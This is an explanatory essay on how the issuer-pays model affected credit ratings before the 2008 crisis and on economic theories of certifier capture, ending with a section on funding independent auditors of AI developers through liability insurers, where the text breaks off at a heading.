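If fees influenced grades, an agency should have given better grades to its biggest clients than to its occasional ones. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, tested this on 672 mortgage-backed and other asset-backed deals from 1999 to 2011, 620 of them European. Banks divided their work unevenly among the agencies. Bank of America brought S&P 76% more business than it brought Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same. Efing and Hau could therefore compare different agencies' grades for the same issuer, so a bank with unusually good loans would not distort the result. They also controlled for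 late payments on the loans and for insurance and other protection.

They turned the grades on each deal into a single number, the average extra interest that investors usually demand on bonds with those grades. For a typical deal it was 0.10 percentage points. An agency that received roughly four times as much business from an issuer gave grades that implied extra interest 0.04 points lower. On a $1 billion deal, that is worth $400,000 a year, about three times S&P's usual maximum fee for rating a mortgage deal. All three agencies granted these favours, which were larger for deals with many tranches and during the boom of 2004 to 2006.

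Efing and Hau measured only relative favours, so their method would not have detected an agency that inflated every client's grades equally. The correlation also doesn't show who was rewarding whom. An agency may have bent its standards for a big client, or the client may have sent more work to whichever agency's honest method happened to suit its deals. The second possibility would still result from letting issuers choose their agency, but it would not require any analyst to bend the standards.

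He, Qian and Strahan used bond prices instead. According to Efing and Hau's summary of the trio's 2011 and 2012 papers, investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities sold by issuers with a large market share. This suggests that investors suspected large issuers of getting flattering grades. But yields measure investors' beliefs, and investors may have had other reasons to charge large issuers more. The finding also implies that the grades did not mislead all investors.

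Researchers disagree about how the pressure worked. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. That would fit rating shopping, in which issuers choose the agency that offers the best rating. By contrast, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. They also found that an agency raised its ratings further above its model's results when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They call this catering because the agency changes its own rating to keep the client. A second rating does not protect investors against catering as it does against shopping.

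Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) found that as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, their ratings tracked bond yields less closely, and they became worse at predicting defaults. New competitors improve quality in most industries, but here the issuers being rated chose the agencies. The study examines competition and does not compare issuers' fees with any other kind of payment. Other researchers found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings once they allowed for differences between industries, so the result is less secure than those on CDOs.

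Between 2009 and 2013, European regulators introduced rules to reduce these pressures while still having issuers pay for ratings. According to Central Banking's *Credit rating agency failures continue despite EU reforms, paper finds*, Karimov, Kara, Downing and Marques-Ibanez compared 12,469 tranches of asset-backed securities issued before and after the rules, from 1998 to 2018. They found that the rules had corrected some, but not all, of the problems in how agencies assessed these securities.

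### Before and after S&P charged issuers

The closest thing to an experiment on the payment model began in 1970, when Moody's started charging companies for bond ratings. S&P didn't do so until July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the agencies' grades on corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's gave higher grades. After the switch, S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's graded the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances could not explain the change.

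S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.10 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

This is the clearest evidence that the source of payment affects grades, but it does not show that the new grades were worse, because S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than investor-paid ones. The issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic grades also tended to precede higher profits. A company may tell an agency it hires things that it would not tell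 a stranger, and this information could have justified raising some grades.

Later evidence favours investor payment. Efing and Hau cite a 2013 study in which Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers, and found that Rapid Ratings was quicker and more accurate. But the two firms differ in many ways besides who pays them, so the 1974 switch is a better test of the effect of payment. The change it produced was far smaller than the gap between AAA and BBB that Griffin and Tang found in CDOs.

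### Why corporate bonds did better

The most obvious problem with blaming the payment model alone is that issuers had also paid for corporate bond ratings for more than thirty years before the crisis, and those ratings held up much better. Hill asks why the agencies, if they were selling high grades, did not sell them to companies too. Under the issuer-pays model, the share of investment-grade corporate debt with Moody's top rating fell from 25% in 1979 to 6.2% in 2001.

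The small number of AAA companies does not prove that the agencies resisted pressure, because companies often do not want an AAA rating. Hill explains that many prefer to borrow more and accept a lower grade, whereas banks designed mortgage securities to be AAA.

The stability of the grades is better evidence. Griffin and Tang report that about 88% of AAA corporate bonds kept that grade in an average year between 1920 and 2008. Of the CDO tranches in their sample that began as AAA, only 36.9% were still AAA in July 2009. The periods are not equivalent, since the corporate figure averages many good and bad years and the CDO figure follows the worst housing crash in decades, but the difference is still very large.

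Hill concludes that issuers' fees may have been necessary for ratings to become so bad but were not sufficient. In her account, the fees gave agencies a "can do" attitude toward giving issuers the grades they wanted, and recent success persuaded the agencies that the new structures worked. She doubts that they knowingly sold false grades, because an agency known for doing so would soon have nothing to sell. Structured-finance lawyers she interviewed described analysts who seemed to believe in their work and demanded better loans in the pools.

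Hill points out a weakness in her own argument from reputation. After the crisis, investors criticized the agencies fiercely but hardly changed how they used ratings. An agency that expected this reaction would have had less to fear from giving undeserved high ratings. Hill thinks this possibility is unlikely.

Regulation cannot explain the difference between the two markets either, since the rules also gave legal value to high grades on corporate bonds. But it may have removed a check on rating inflation. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that investors who needed high ratings to satisfy regulators or their own guidelines had little reason to complain when sellers shopped for grades. They might have pressed for the same grades if they had paid the agency themselves.

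Mortgage securities were also newer than corporate bonds and easier for banks to redesign. Efing and Hau found that rating favours were largest on the most complicated deals, which suggests that issuers' fees do more harm when a rating is hard to check.

### House prices and the limits of inflation

A wrong assumption about house prices was enough to make many ratings fail, regardless of the payment model. According to Lucas, JP Morgan's analysts forecast in February 2007 that 20 of 40 subprime bonds rated BBB- would default if house prices stayed flat that year, and that 36 would default if prices fell 3%. Prices fell by about 6% over the next seven months. An honest analyst who was wrong about house prices by a few percentage points would therefore have been wrong about nearly all of these bonds.

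Mortgage CDOs were made from such bonds, so their AAA tranches failed as well. Griffin and Tang's figures allow a rough comparison between the size of the inflation and the size of the failure. The table shows, for each kind of CDO, how far the agency went beyond its model and how many AAA ratings had been downgraded by July 2009.

| What the CDO held | AAA share above what the model allowed | AAA ratings downgraded |
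|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | 10.4 points | 24.0% |
| Corporate loans | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Mostly mortgage securities | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Other CDOs | 14.7 points | 63.0% |

The agency inflated the ratings of mortgage CDOs least, yet these CDOs failed most often. Ratings of corporate loan CDOs were inflated twice as much, but far fewer were downgraded. The figure for corporate bond CDOs is less comparable because many dated from before 2002 and some had already been repaid. Within each kind of CDO, more inflation still meant more downgrades. But the differences between kinds are too large, and in the wrong direction, for inflating ratings above the model's results to be the main cause of the downgrades.

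A larger cushion does little to protect AAA holders when almost everything in the pool fails together. In the $100 million CDO described earlier, a 4% loss on every mortgage pool cost the AAA holders $50 million of their $75 million, or 67%. If the agency had limited the AAA tranche to $67 million, eight points less, the holders would still have lost $42 million, or 63%.

In a pool with moderate losses, the same kind of inflation can decide whether AAA investors lose anything. The average CDO of corporate loans had 72.6% rated AAA, while the model allowed 56.6%. If such a pool lost 35% of its value, the actual AAA tranche would lose about a tenth of its value, while a tranche of the size the model allowed would lose nothing.

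These figures leave out any influence that issuers had on the rating model. S&P has acknowledged that concern for its relations with issuers affected the timing of updates to its CDO model, which assumed far too few joint defaults. A study that measures ratings against the agency's own model treats any errors that commercial pressure caused in that model as honest mistakes. The payment model therefore explains more of the failure than the adjustments alone suggest, but nobody has measured how much more.

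There is also evidence that honest error was widespread. Hill notes that sophisticated investors with a lot of money at stake made the same mistake as the agencies. So did AIG and the specialist bond insurers.

### What AAA investors lost

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, followed non-government-backed American mortgage securities through 2013. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, puts total losses at less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis.

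AAA securities lost 2.3% on average. A passage quoted in a blog post, *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), gives a loss of 0.42% for subprime AAA securities and 2.2% for AAA securities backed by prime loans. The average for all AAA securities is higher than either figure, so those backed by Alt-A loans must have lost more. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA securities was modest, and they dispute the usual view that bad ratings of mortgage securities were a major factor in the crisis.

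Those losses are small for an ordinary bond but not for an AAA one. Fitch's limit for an AAA tranche of a CDO, for example, was a 0.08% chance of default over seven years, so the expected loss was at most 0.08% even if investors lost everything in a default. Subprime AAA securities lost about five times that, and AAA mortgage securities as a whole lost nearly thirty times that. One crash cannot disprove a small probability, but S&P has described AAA as the grade for bonds that could survive a slump as bad as the Great Depression. Ospina and Uhlig accept that even 0.42% could be considered large.

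More than 90% of the subprime AAA securities issued in 2006 and 2007 fell to junk, even though such securities lost very little. S&P and Fitch grade the probability of default, and a bond that repays all but 1% of its principal has still defaulted, so a junk grade can be correct for a bond that repays nearly everything.

The good result for subprime AAA investors also depended on losses in the tranches below theirs. CDOs held many of the BBB tranches, and the CDOs' own AAA tranches then failed. Ospina and Uhlig left CDOs out of their study, yet CDOs built from mortgage and other asset-backed securities accounted for 42% of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide. The study's figures are good evidence that the agencies rated the original AAA mortgage securities less badly than people assume, but they don't cover the CDO ratings, where Griffin and Tang found the inflation.

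Mandel (2020) makes another argument from outcomes in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a defence of the issuer-pays model for the Progressive Policy Institute. Mandel combined Moody's and S&P's figures for mortgage securities and CDOs rated in 2006 and found that those with higher grades defaulted less often over the next ten years. The agencies had therefore ranked the securities correctly even in the worst year of the boom. But an agency that raised every security by three grades would leave the ranking unchanged and still mislead investors who relied on the grade to decide how much capital to hold. Mandel also argues that most buyers want several ratings and demand higher yields from bonds with only one, so they correct some of the bias themselves. However, the CDO tranches that both Moody's and S&P had rated AAA suggest that this safeguard is weak.

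### Ratings after the fees stopped

If fees were the whole explanation, ratings should have become accurate once there were no fees left to win. Lucas used the collapse of the subprime market to test this. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006 and almost none after the end of 2007. New subprime CDOs disappeared too. S&P could hardly win new subprime business by keeping old ratings high, and public criticism gave it a strong reason to correct them.

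In July 2008, UBS's analysts identified 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their principal. S&P still rated 39 of these investment grade, and rated only 36 of the 257 CC, the grade Lucas considers right for a bond certain to default. All 257 eventually lost everything. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge the bonds, and that taking issuers out of the process would not have given them that skill.

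The test has weaknesses. Lucas had worked on the UBS forecasts used as the benchmark, although the outcome confirmed them. S&P was also still rating other securities for the same banks, and a fast downgrade would have drawn attention to its earlier mistakes. Its monitoring staff had been overstretched for years, so the delay may have come from understaffing rather than poor analysts. Lucas also compares S&P's AAA ratings with market prices, which in July 2008 implied losses of 11% to 56% on the last AAA bonds in line for repayment. Ospina and Uhlig's figures suggest that market prices were too low for subprime AAA bonds in general, although the last in line were the riskiest and may have lost more after 2013.

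Lucas blames the issuer-pays model for part of the problem. S&P could sell ratings without being good at analysis, because issuers wanted high grades and regulators required investors to use ratings. Lucas argues that over decades the firm lost abilities it did not need to earn money. Economists cannot detect this kind of harm by comparing a grade with the agency's model, since the firm would have neglected the model too. Lucas would let issuers keep paying for ratings but require the agencies to earn as much from research sold to investors, who could stop buying if the analysis was poor.

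## When a certifier can be bought: the theory of capture

Laboratories, accountants and safety inspectors also sell their judgments to the people they judge, yet Strausz (2004) noted in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* that documented cases of capture are relatively rare. Economists explain why only some certifiers are captured by comparing what a false verdict is worth with what the certifier would lose by giving one.

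### What an industry can gain

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler began with the benefits an industry can seek from the state: money, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on rival products, and fixed prices. He thought industries usually prefer barriers to cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it. When he wrote in 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

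The rating agencies had a barrier to entry of this kind. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, report that the SEC's list of recognised agencies began with seven firms in 1975. Mergers reduced these to three, and the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003. An industry can benefit from such a barrier without having asked for it, so the benefit alone does not prove capture.

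Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks, with mixed results. The length of railway hauls, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together accounted for half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Sam Peltzman later offered a less absolute version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he pointed out that even useful safety rules can favour large firms, which can afford to comply.

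Stigler explained who gains from a captured regulator, but he said less about how an individual official comes to write a false report.

### The side deal between judge and judged

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled capture as a secret bargain among three parties. An owner who cannot check a worker's output hires a supervisor to do it. Suppose the worker loses $100 if the supervisor reports faulty pieces, and the supervisor earns a fixed wage. If the two cannot make private deals, the supervisor has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly pay the supervisor, any bribe below $100 leaves both better off than an honest report would. In Tirole's simplest case, the supervisor always hides the faults, and an owner who expects this would not hire one.

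The secret reward is rarely money, because a bribe leaves evidence. Tirole's examples are workers who avoid making trouble for a lenient foreman and defence contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. The contractor can say that it hired the official for his talent. Such favours depend on trust, so long relationships make collusion easier. Tirole thought this helped to explain why organisations move supervisors around and pay outside consultants who know less about the business. Rating agencies, by contrast, worked with the same few banks every week.

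A fixed wage also has a weakness when inspection takes effort. In Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006), the worker can pay the supervisor not to inspect at all. The supervisor then has no findings to lie about, so there is no false report for the owner to discover.

Tirole saw that the owner could restore the supervisor's motive by tying pay to some result connected with the quality of the work, provided the owner eventually observes one. Loss-linked pay rests on this principle. But results also depend on luck, so the owner will have to pay the supervisor extra for bearing the risk unless the supervisor is indifferent to it.

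Another approach is to make the false report less valuable. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) applied the three-party model to Congress, a regulatory agency and the firm it regulates. Suppose the agency knows that the firm's costs are low. If the firm can keep whatever it saves, it gains a great deal when the agency hides this from Congress. If the price only covers the firm's actual costs, the firm gains little. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture leads governments to choose weaker incentives for firms, giving up some efficiency to reduce what a firm can gain from a false report. The Dodd-Frank Act's instruction to remove ratings from federal rules similarly makes a false rating less valuable.

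### Strausz's model of an honest certifier

Tirole's supervisor has no reputation to protect. Strausz asked when the fear of losing future customers is enough to keep a certifier honest.

In his model, a new seller arrives each period with one item for sale. Its quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay exactly that number. The seller knows the quality, but buyers learn it only after buying and using the item. Without a certifier, every item sells for the average, 0.5, so sellers of good items are underpaid.

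Now a certifier offers to check an item and announce its true quality for a fee, p. Each check costs the certifier c. Sellers of good items will pay for this, so buyers infer that an uncertified item is one of the poorer ones and offer less for it. In equilibrium, sellers buy a certificate if their item's quality is at least 2p. The remaining items have qualities between 0 and 2p, so they sell for their average, p. A seller whose item has quality exactly 2p receives p with or without a certificate, because 2p less the fee is also p.

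A share 1 − 2p of sellers therefore pays for certificates, and the certifier's average profit per period is (1 − 2p)(p − c). If checking costs nothing (c = 0), profit is highest at a fee of p = 0.25. Half the sellers then buy certificates, and the certifier earns 0.125 per period.

The certifier can also cheat by offering, before it inspects an item, to certify the item as perfect in return for a secret payment. A false certificate raises the price of a worthless item from p to 1, so the seller would pay up to 1 − p. A smaller bribe would attract more sellers, but Strausz proves that the largest one tempts the certifier most. By cheating, the certifier also saves the cost of checking.

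A bribe may be worth less to the certifier than it costs the seller. Strausz represents this by λ, the value to the certifier of each dollar of bribe. Sony Pictures, which paid a $325,000 fine in 2002 for inventing reviews of its own films, was both seller and certifier, so λ was 1. Enron allegedly rewarded its auditor, Arthur Andersen, with other profitable work. That work took effort, so λ would have been below 1.

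After using the item, buyers discover the lie and never trust the certifier again, so it loses all its later profits. How much this matters depends on its patience, δ, the value today of a dollar received one period from now. If δ is 0.9, for example, next period's dollar is worth 90 cents today, and the dollar after that is worth 81 cents. A profit repeated in every future period is worth δ/(1 − δ) times its amount. The certifier stays honest if the bribe is worth no more to it than its future profits:

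λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

Solving for δ gives the least patience at which honesty survives:

δ ≥ λ(1 − p) / [λ(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(p − c)]

If λ = 1 and c = 0, bribes keep their full value and checking is free. At the fee of 0.25, the largest bribe is 0.75 and the patience threshold is 0.75/0.875, or about 0.857. At that threshold, future profits of 0.125 per period are worth six times that amount, or 0.75, which equals the bribe, so a less patient certifier would take it.

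The table applies the formula to four fees. The last column extends the formula by halving the certifier's future profits, as if it shared the market with one equal rival. The figures in that column are not Strausz's.

| Fee | Sellers who buy a certificate | Profit per period | Largest bribe | Patience needed by a sole certifier | Patience needed with half the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
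| 0.10 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.918 | 0.957 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.923 |
| 0.293 | 41% | 0.121 | 0.707 | 0.854 | 0.921 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.080 | 0.600 | 0.882 | 0.938 |

The threshold for a sole certifier is lowest, at about 0.854, when the fee is about 0.293. This is above the most profitable fee, 0.25, even though higher profits give the certifier more to lose. Raising the fee slightly above 0.25 hardly reduces profits but noticeably reduces the bribe, because some fairly good sellers stop buying certificates, the average uncertified item improves, and a dishonest seller gains less from a false certificate. If the fee rises much further, the certifier loses too many customers and becomes easier to bribe again.

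Costly checking makes honesty harder to sustain. If each check costs 0.1 and the fee stays at 0.25, the profit falls from 0.125 to 0.075 and the threshold rises from 0.857 to 0.909. If checking is free and the certifier can keep only half the value of a bribe, the threshold falls to 0.75 because taking bribes is less profitable.

The size of the bribe also depends on how much a certificate tells buyers. In Pollrich and Wagner, *Informational opacity and honest certification*, a certifier can protect itself by giving vaguer verdicts. If the certifier in Strausz's market announced only whether an item was in the top half, items that passed would sell for 0.75 on average and the others for 0.25. A false pass would then be worth 0.5, compared with 0.75 for a false perfect score when the fee is 0.25. Buyers would learn less about each item but could trust the verdict more easily.

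### Why rivals can make honesty harder

If the certifier charging 0.293 keeps only half the future business, it needs patience of about 0.92, instead of 0.854, to stay honest. At 0.854 it would wait one period for a return of about 17%, and at 0.92 for about 9%. Competition raises the patience needed because a rival takes part of the future income that honesty protects, while one false certificate is worth as much as before.

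Strausz concluded that honest certification tends towards monopoly, because a sole certifier can stay honest at a lower fee than several certifiers that share the market. If a competing certifier cut its fee below the level at which honesty is profitable, buyers would realise it had too little to lose and stop believing its certificates.

The same reasoning explains why sellers use outside certifiers. A seller who stays in business could build his own reputation, but if he shares the market with many others, he rarely gets a turn to sell and has little future income to protect. With free checking and λ = 1, an outside certifier needs less patience to stay honest than the sellers do when three or more of them take turns, because it collects fees from all of them but can sell only one false certificate before buyers find out.

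Strausz applied this argument to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting work that American auditors could do for the companies they audited. He warned that the law might make capture more likely by reducing auditors' future income. But consulting was also a way to reward a lenient auditor, so the law should have reduced λ as well. In his formula, halving both λ and the profit from honest work has no net effect on capture, so whether the law helped depends on which fell by the larger proportion.

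The case for monopoly also assumes that buyers would abandon a sole certifier that lied to them. But Bolton and colleagues mention the possibility that buyers would stay because, unlike a duopolist's customers, they have no rival to turn to. If buyers must have some certificate, a monopoly may survive a scandal that would ruin a firm with a competitor.

### Shopping among honest certifiers

In Bolton and colleagues' model of rating agencies, issuers can ask for a rating and hide it if they dislike the result, which sellers in Strausz's model cannot do with a certificate. Half of all investments are good and never default, and the rest are bad and sometimes do. An agency receives an imperfect signal about each investment and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, and it never pays for a bad one.

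In Bolton and colleagues' model, investors are either sophisticated or trusting. Sophisticated investors understand that the agency has a conflict of interest and allow for it. Trusting investors believe the rating, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on the result. The agency gives every investment a good rating if its fee is larger than the expected loss from being caught. When more investors are trusting, a good rating is more valuable and the fee is higher. Ratings should therefore be inflated more in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are less likely to expose a false rating.

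Competition among agencies adds a problem even if none of them lies, because an issuer can publish a good rating and hide the bad ones. Suppose each agency judges an investment correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. A bad investment then has a 20% chance of getting a good rating from one agency, a 36% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) of getting at least one from two agencies, and a 49% chance from three. Sophisticated investors notice that a rating is missing, but trusting ones do not, and the issuer may set a high price that only trusting investors will pay.

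For this reason, Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies serve the market worse than one honest agency, even though two opinions contain more information. Two honest agencies are still better than one that lies, but this comparison favours competition only when there are few trusting investors and a second opinion adds little to the first. In an extended model, where an agency's reputation depends on its own future profits, agencies are equally likely to lie whether there are one or two of them, and monopoly is always better.

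The prediction is consistent with Becker and Milbourn's evidence that ratings got worse as Fitch grew, but it depends on issuers being able to hide ratings. Bolton and colleagues calculate that a market with two agencies would work better if every issuer had to buy both ratings instead of choosing between them. The agencies would then earn their fees whatever they reported, and investors would see both ratings.

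A weaker reform came in June 2008, when Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three large agencies that issuers would pay them for their initial analysis in advance. In the model, this removes the agencies' reason to lie, but issuers can still hide a bad rating unless publication is compulsory. An agency that has already been paid also has no financial reason to analyse the investment carefully, just as Tirole's supervisor on a fixed wage has no reason to make an effort. Bolton and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to check the agencies' methods too.

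### Why complicated products invite shopping

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, asked why a payment system dating from the 1970s caused trouble only decades later. In their model, rating agencies never lie, and each agency's estimate of an asset's value is right on average. Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset complex if the estimates vary widely around its true value.

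An issuer gains little by choosing among rating agencies when an asset is simple, because their estimates are nearly the same, but it can gain a lot when the asset is complex. Suppose the agencies' estimates of a $100 bond are unbiased and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20 cents. The higher of two estimates is then about 11 cents too high on average. If the standard deviation is $2, the higher of two is on average $1.13 too high, and the highest of three is $1.69 too high. An issuer that publishes only the highest estimate therefore gets an inflated rating on average, even though each agency's estimates are unbiased.

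If an asset becomes so complex that its ratings carry almost no information, investors ignore them and issuers stop paying for them. In a numerical example, Skreta and Veldkamp found that the bias grew with complexity until complexity reached that point. Up to a point, shopping also gives issuers a reason to design more complex assets, because when agencies' opinions differ more, the highest one is higher. Adding a rating agency can increase the bias and never reduces it.

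The theory requires investors to believe the published rating. If they knew how issuers chose which ratings to show, they would treat a missing rating as bad news, and issuers would have to publish every rating. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors judged the new products by their experience of simpler ones, for which published ratings had been accurate. Investors could recognise the bias only after seeing how enough complex products performed. This assumption is plausible for the first years of a new market but cannot explain a bias that lasts for decades.

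Skreta and Veldkamp suggested two remedies and saw a drawback in each. The first is to have investors pay for ratings. Investors use ratings to decide what to bid, so they have less reason than issuers to shop for favorable ones. But the free-riding that worried Manns could leave investors with less information than biased ratings gave them. The second is to have a single regulated agency rate every bond. This would end ratings shopping, but the agency would have little reason to do the work well.

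### When the truth takes years to come out

Strausz's model assumes that buyers discover a lie before the next seller arrives, so a certifier with frequent business has almost no reason to cheat. Suppose a seller arrives every month, the fee is 0.25, checking is free, and the certifier discounts future income by 10% a year. Its future profits from staying honest are then worth about 15.7, roughly twenty times the largest bribe.

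If discovery takes years, the certifier can sell many false certificates before buyers discover the first one. Each month it offers a false certificate for 0.75. Half the sellers accept, and the other half pay 0.25 for an honest certificate, so it earns 0.5 a month on average, four times its honest income. When buyers discover the first lie, it loses all future income. With a 10% discount rate, lying earns more than staying honest if discovery takes more than about three years. Having more sellers hardly changes the result, because it raises dishonest and honest income in the same proportion.

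Strausz did not study this case, and the calculation assumes that buyers don't grow suspicious when half of all items have a perfect certificate. They might well do so, although investors accepted CDOs in which, on average, three quarters of the pool was rated AAA. An outside certifier has the advantage that it can sell only one false certificate at a time, but it loses this advantage when false certificates take years to detect.

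The truth about mortgage securities emerged slowly, and S&P still counted few defaults in September 2007. Even a default does not show whether the agency lied. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can see whether an agency reported its signal honestly, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". In practice, Griffin and Tang needed an agency's internal records to compare its ratings with its model, and Senate investigators needed its emails.

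Reputation is weaker when buyers can't be sure who lied. If they have only an even chance of recognising a lie, the certifier's expected loss is halved, and the threshold at a fee of 0.293 rises from 0.854 to about 0.92, the same increase a rival causes. Buyers may also punish honest certifiers for bad luck. Strausz accepted that imperfect detection needs a more complicated theory, in which customers may sometimes abandon a certifier on suspicion alone.

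Reputation also protects buyers less when a risky product brings in much of the certifier's income. Bolton and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a single agency earns trust by rating accurately and may then use that trust to sell inflated ratings. The agency has less reason to be truthful when more of its business comes from complex products.

A rating agency has more to gain from inflating ratings on complex products when they provide more of its income. Suppose an honest agency earns $100 million a year and loses the fees from half the complex products it sees because it refuses them good ratings. If complex products provide $10 million of its income, lying about them would bring in another $10 million a year but put the whole $100 million at risk. If they provide $90 million, lying would bring in another $90 million a year for the same risk. With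 a 10% discount rate, the first agency would gain by lying only if discovery took more than 25 years, while the second would gain if it took more than about eight. At S&P, structured products made up nearly half of ratings revenue by 2007.

Expected future business can also shrink suddenly. In the extended model by Bolton and colleagues, agencies inflate ratings if they value next period's profits less than today's, as they might near the end of a boom. An agency's managers may start to value future profits less before its shareholders do if they expect to collect their bonuses and leave.

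Customers may stay with a certifier even after its dishonesty is exposed. Strausz took Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal as support for his assumption that buyers abandon a dishonest certifier, but that case is unusual. *Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett, 2011) lists many failures by respected certifiers, including the accounting firms now called PwC and EY, which were implicated in the fraud at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991. Both are still among the largest in the world.

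Barnett's explanation is that customers cannot easily leave an established certifier. A new one needs years to earn a reputation, and switching to it costs money. The incumbent can therefore let its work deteriorate until customers are almost ready to leave. It still has a reason to avoid complete failure, which is why certification usually works tolerably well. But the loss of trust that Strausz treats as total may be partial or temporary, and in his formula a partial loss of future profits has the same effect as a smaller business.

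Barnett doubts that regulators can easily correct this. If they make it easier for new firms to compete, they may reduce the profits that give the incumbent something to protect. He sees a different safeguard in the certifier's legal form. Many successful certifiers of consumer goods are non-profits, and accounting firms were traditionally partnerships. These forms limit how much money managers or owners can take out, so a bribe is worth less to the people who would have to accept it, much as if λ were lower. In the years before 2008, almost all the leading certifiers in finance gave up these forms and became companies that could distribute profits freely. Barnett thinks certifiers with the restricted forms fail less often, but he does not claim that regulators should require them for everyone, since ordinary companies may have other advantages.

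## How an auditor's pay could be tied to an insurer's losses

To deter a supervisor from hiding faults, Tirole proposed tying the supervisor's pay to some result that the owner eventually sees. For an AI company, that result could be the claims on its liability insurance. An auditor that passed a dangerous system would earn less when the insurer paid for the damage, even if nobody could prove that the auditor had been careless. People who want insurers to help govern AI rely on this logic, but they have written much more about the insurer's potential losses than about the auditor's.

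### The proposals for AI

In July 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported the public launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI products and arranges insurance for them. The company had raised $15 million, some of it from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. In an essay that month, its founders Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang recommended the kind of service they had just begun to sell, contrasting Moody's with insurers, which can go bankrupt if they misjudge a risk.

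In a podcast interview that November, The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the host, who had invested in AIUC, asked Kvist and Dattani how it would avoid the rating agencies' fate. Kvist replied that Moody's had nothing financial at stake beyond trust, whereas insurance would give AIUC "skin in the game". Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while established insurers carry the risk. The insurers would pay AIUC according to the underwriting result, so it would earn more in a good year and little or nothing after heavy claims. Kvist added that after large losses the insurers would stop working with AIUC, and it would go out of business.

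But developers also pay AIUC yearly for certification, and Kvist accepted the host's guess that prices ran from five figures to six. AIUC would therefore have two sources of income, and only its income from insurers would shrink if its audits were too lenient. Dattani was describing AIUC's own pay and did not extend the idea to outside auditors.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil criticises American bills that would have the state license private verifiers and typically let AI developers choose and pay them. He expects developers to shop for the most lenient verifier, as issuers shopped for ratings. Under his alternative, developers would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would do the verifying. An insurer that charged too little would lose money on claims, and one that charged too much would lose customers. The government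 would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which it could do without judging whether a model is safe.

In Weil's proposal, the insurer could employ its own specialists or hire an independent firm to do the evaluation. Weil relies on the fact that the insurer, as the firm's client, loses money if the evaluation is wrong, and does not suggest varying the firm's fee with the claims. Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor, and so argues that insurers should also have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

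Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more cautious. They note that AI assessors are now funded by philanthropy and payments from AI companies, and list other possible funders, including insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers and an industry levy. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, and call insurers "natural principals for auditing services", meaning natural clients for auditors. But they found little evidence on how well any of these funding models works, so they recommended research rather than a particular model. They discuss who should pay the auditor, but not whether the pay should depend on claims.

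These endorsements overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 co-authors, including Dattani and Weil, although the paper states that not every author endorses every claim in it.

### Four ways to answer to an insurer

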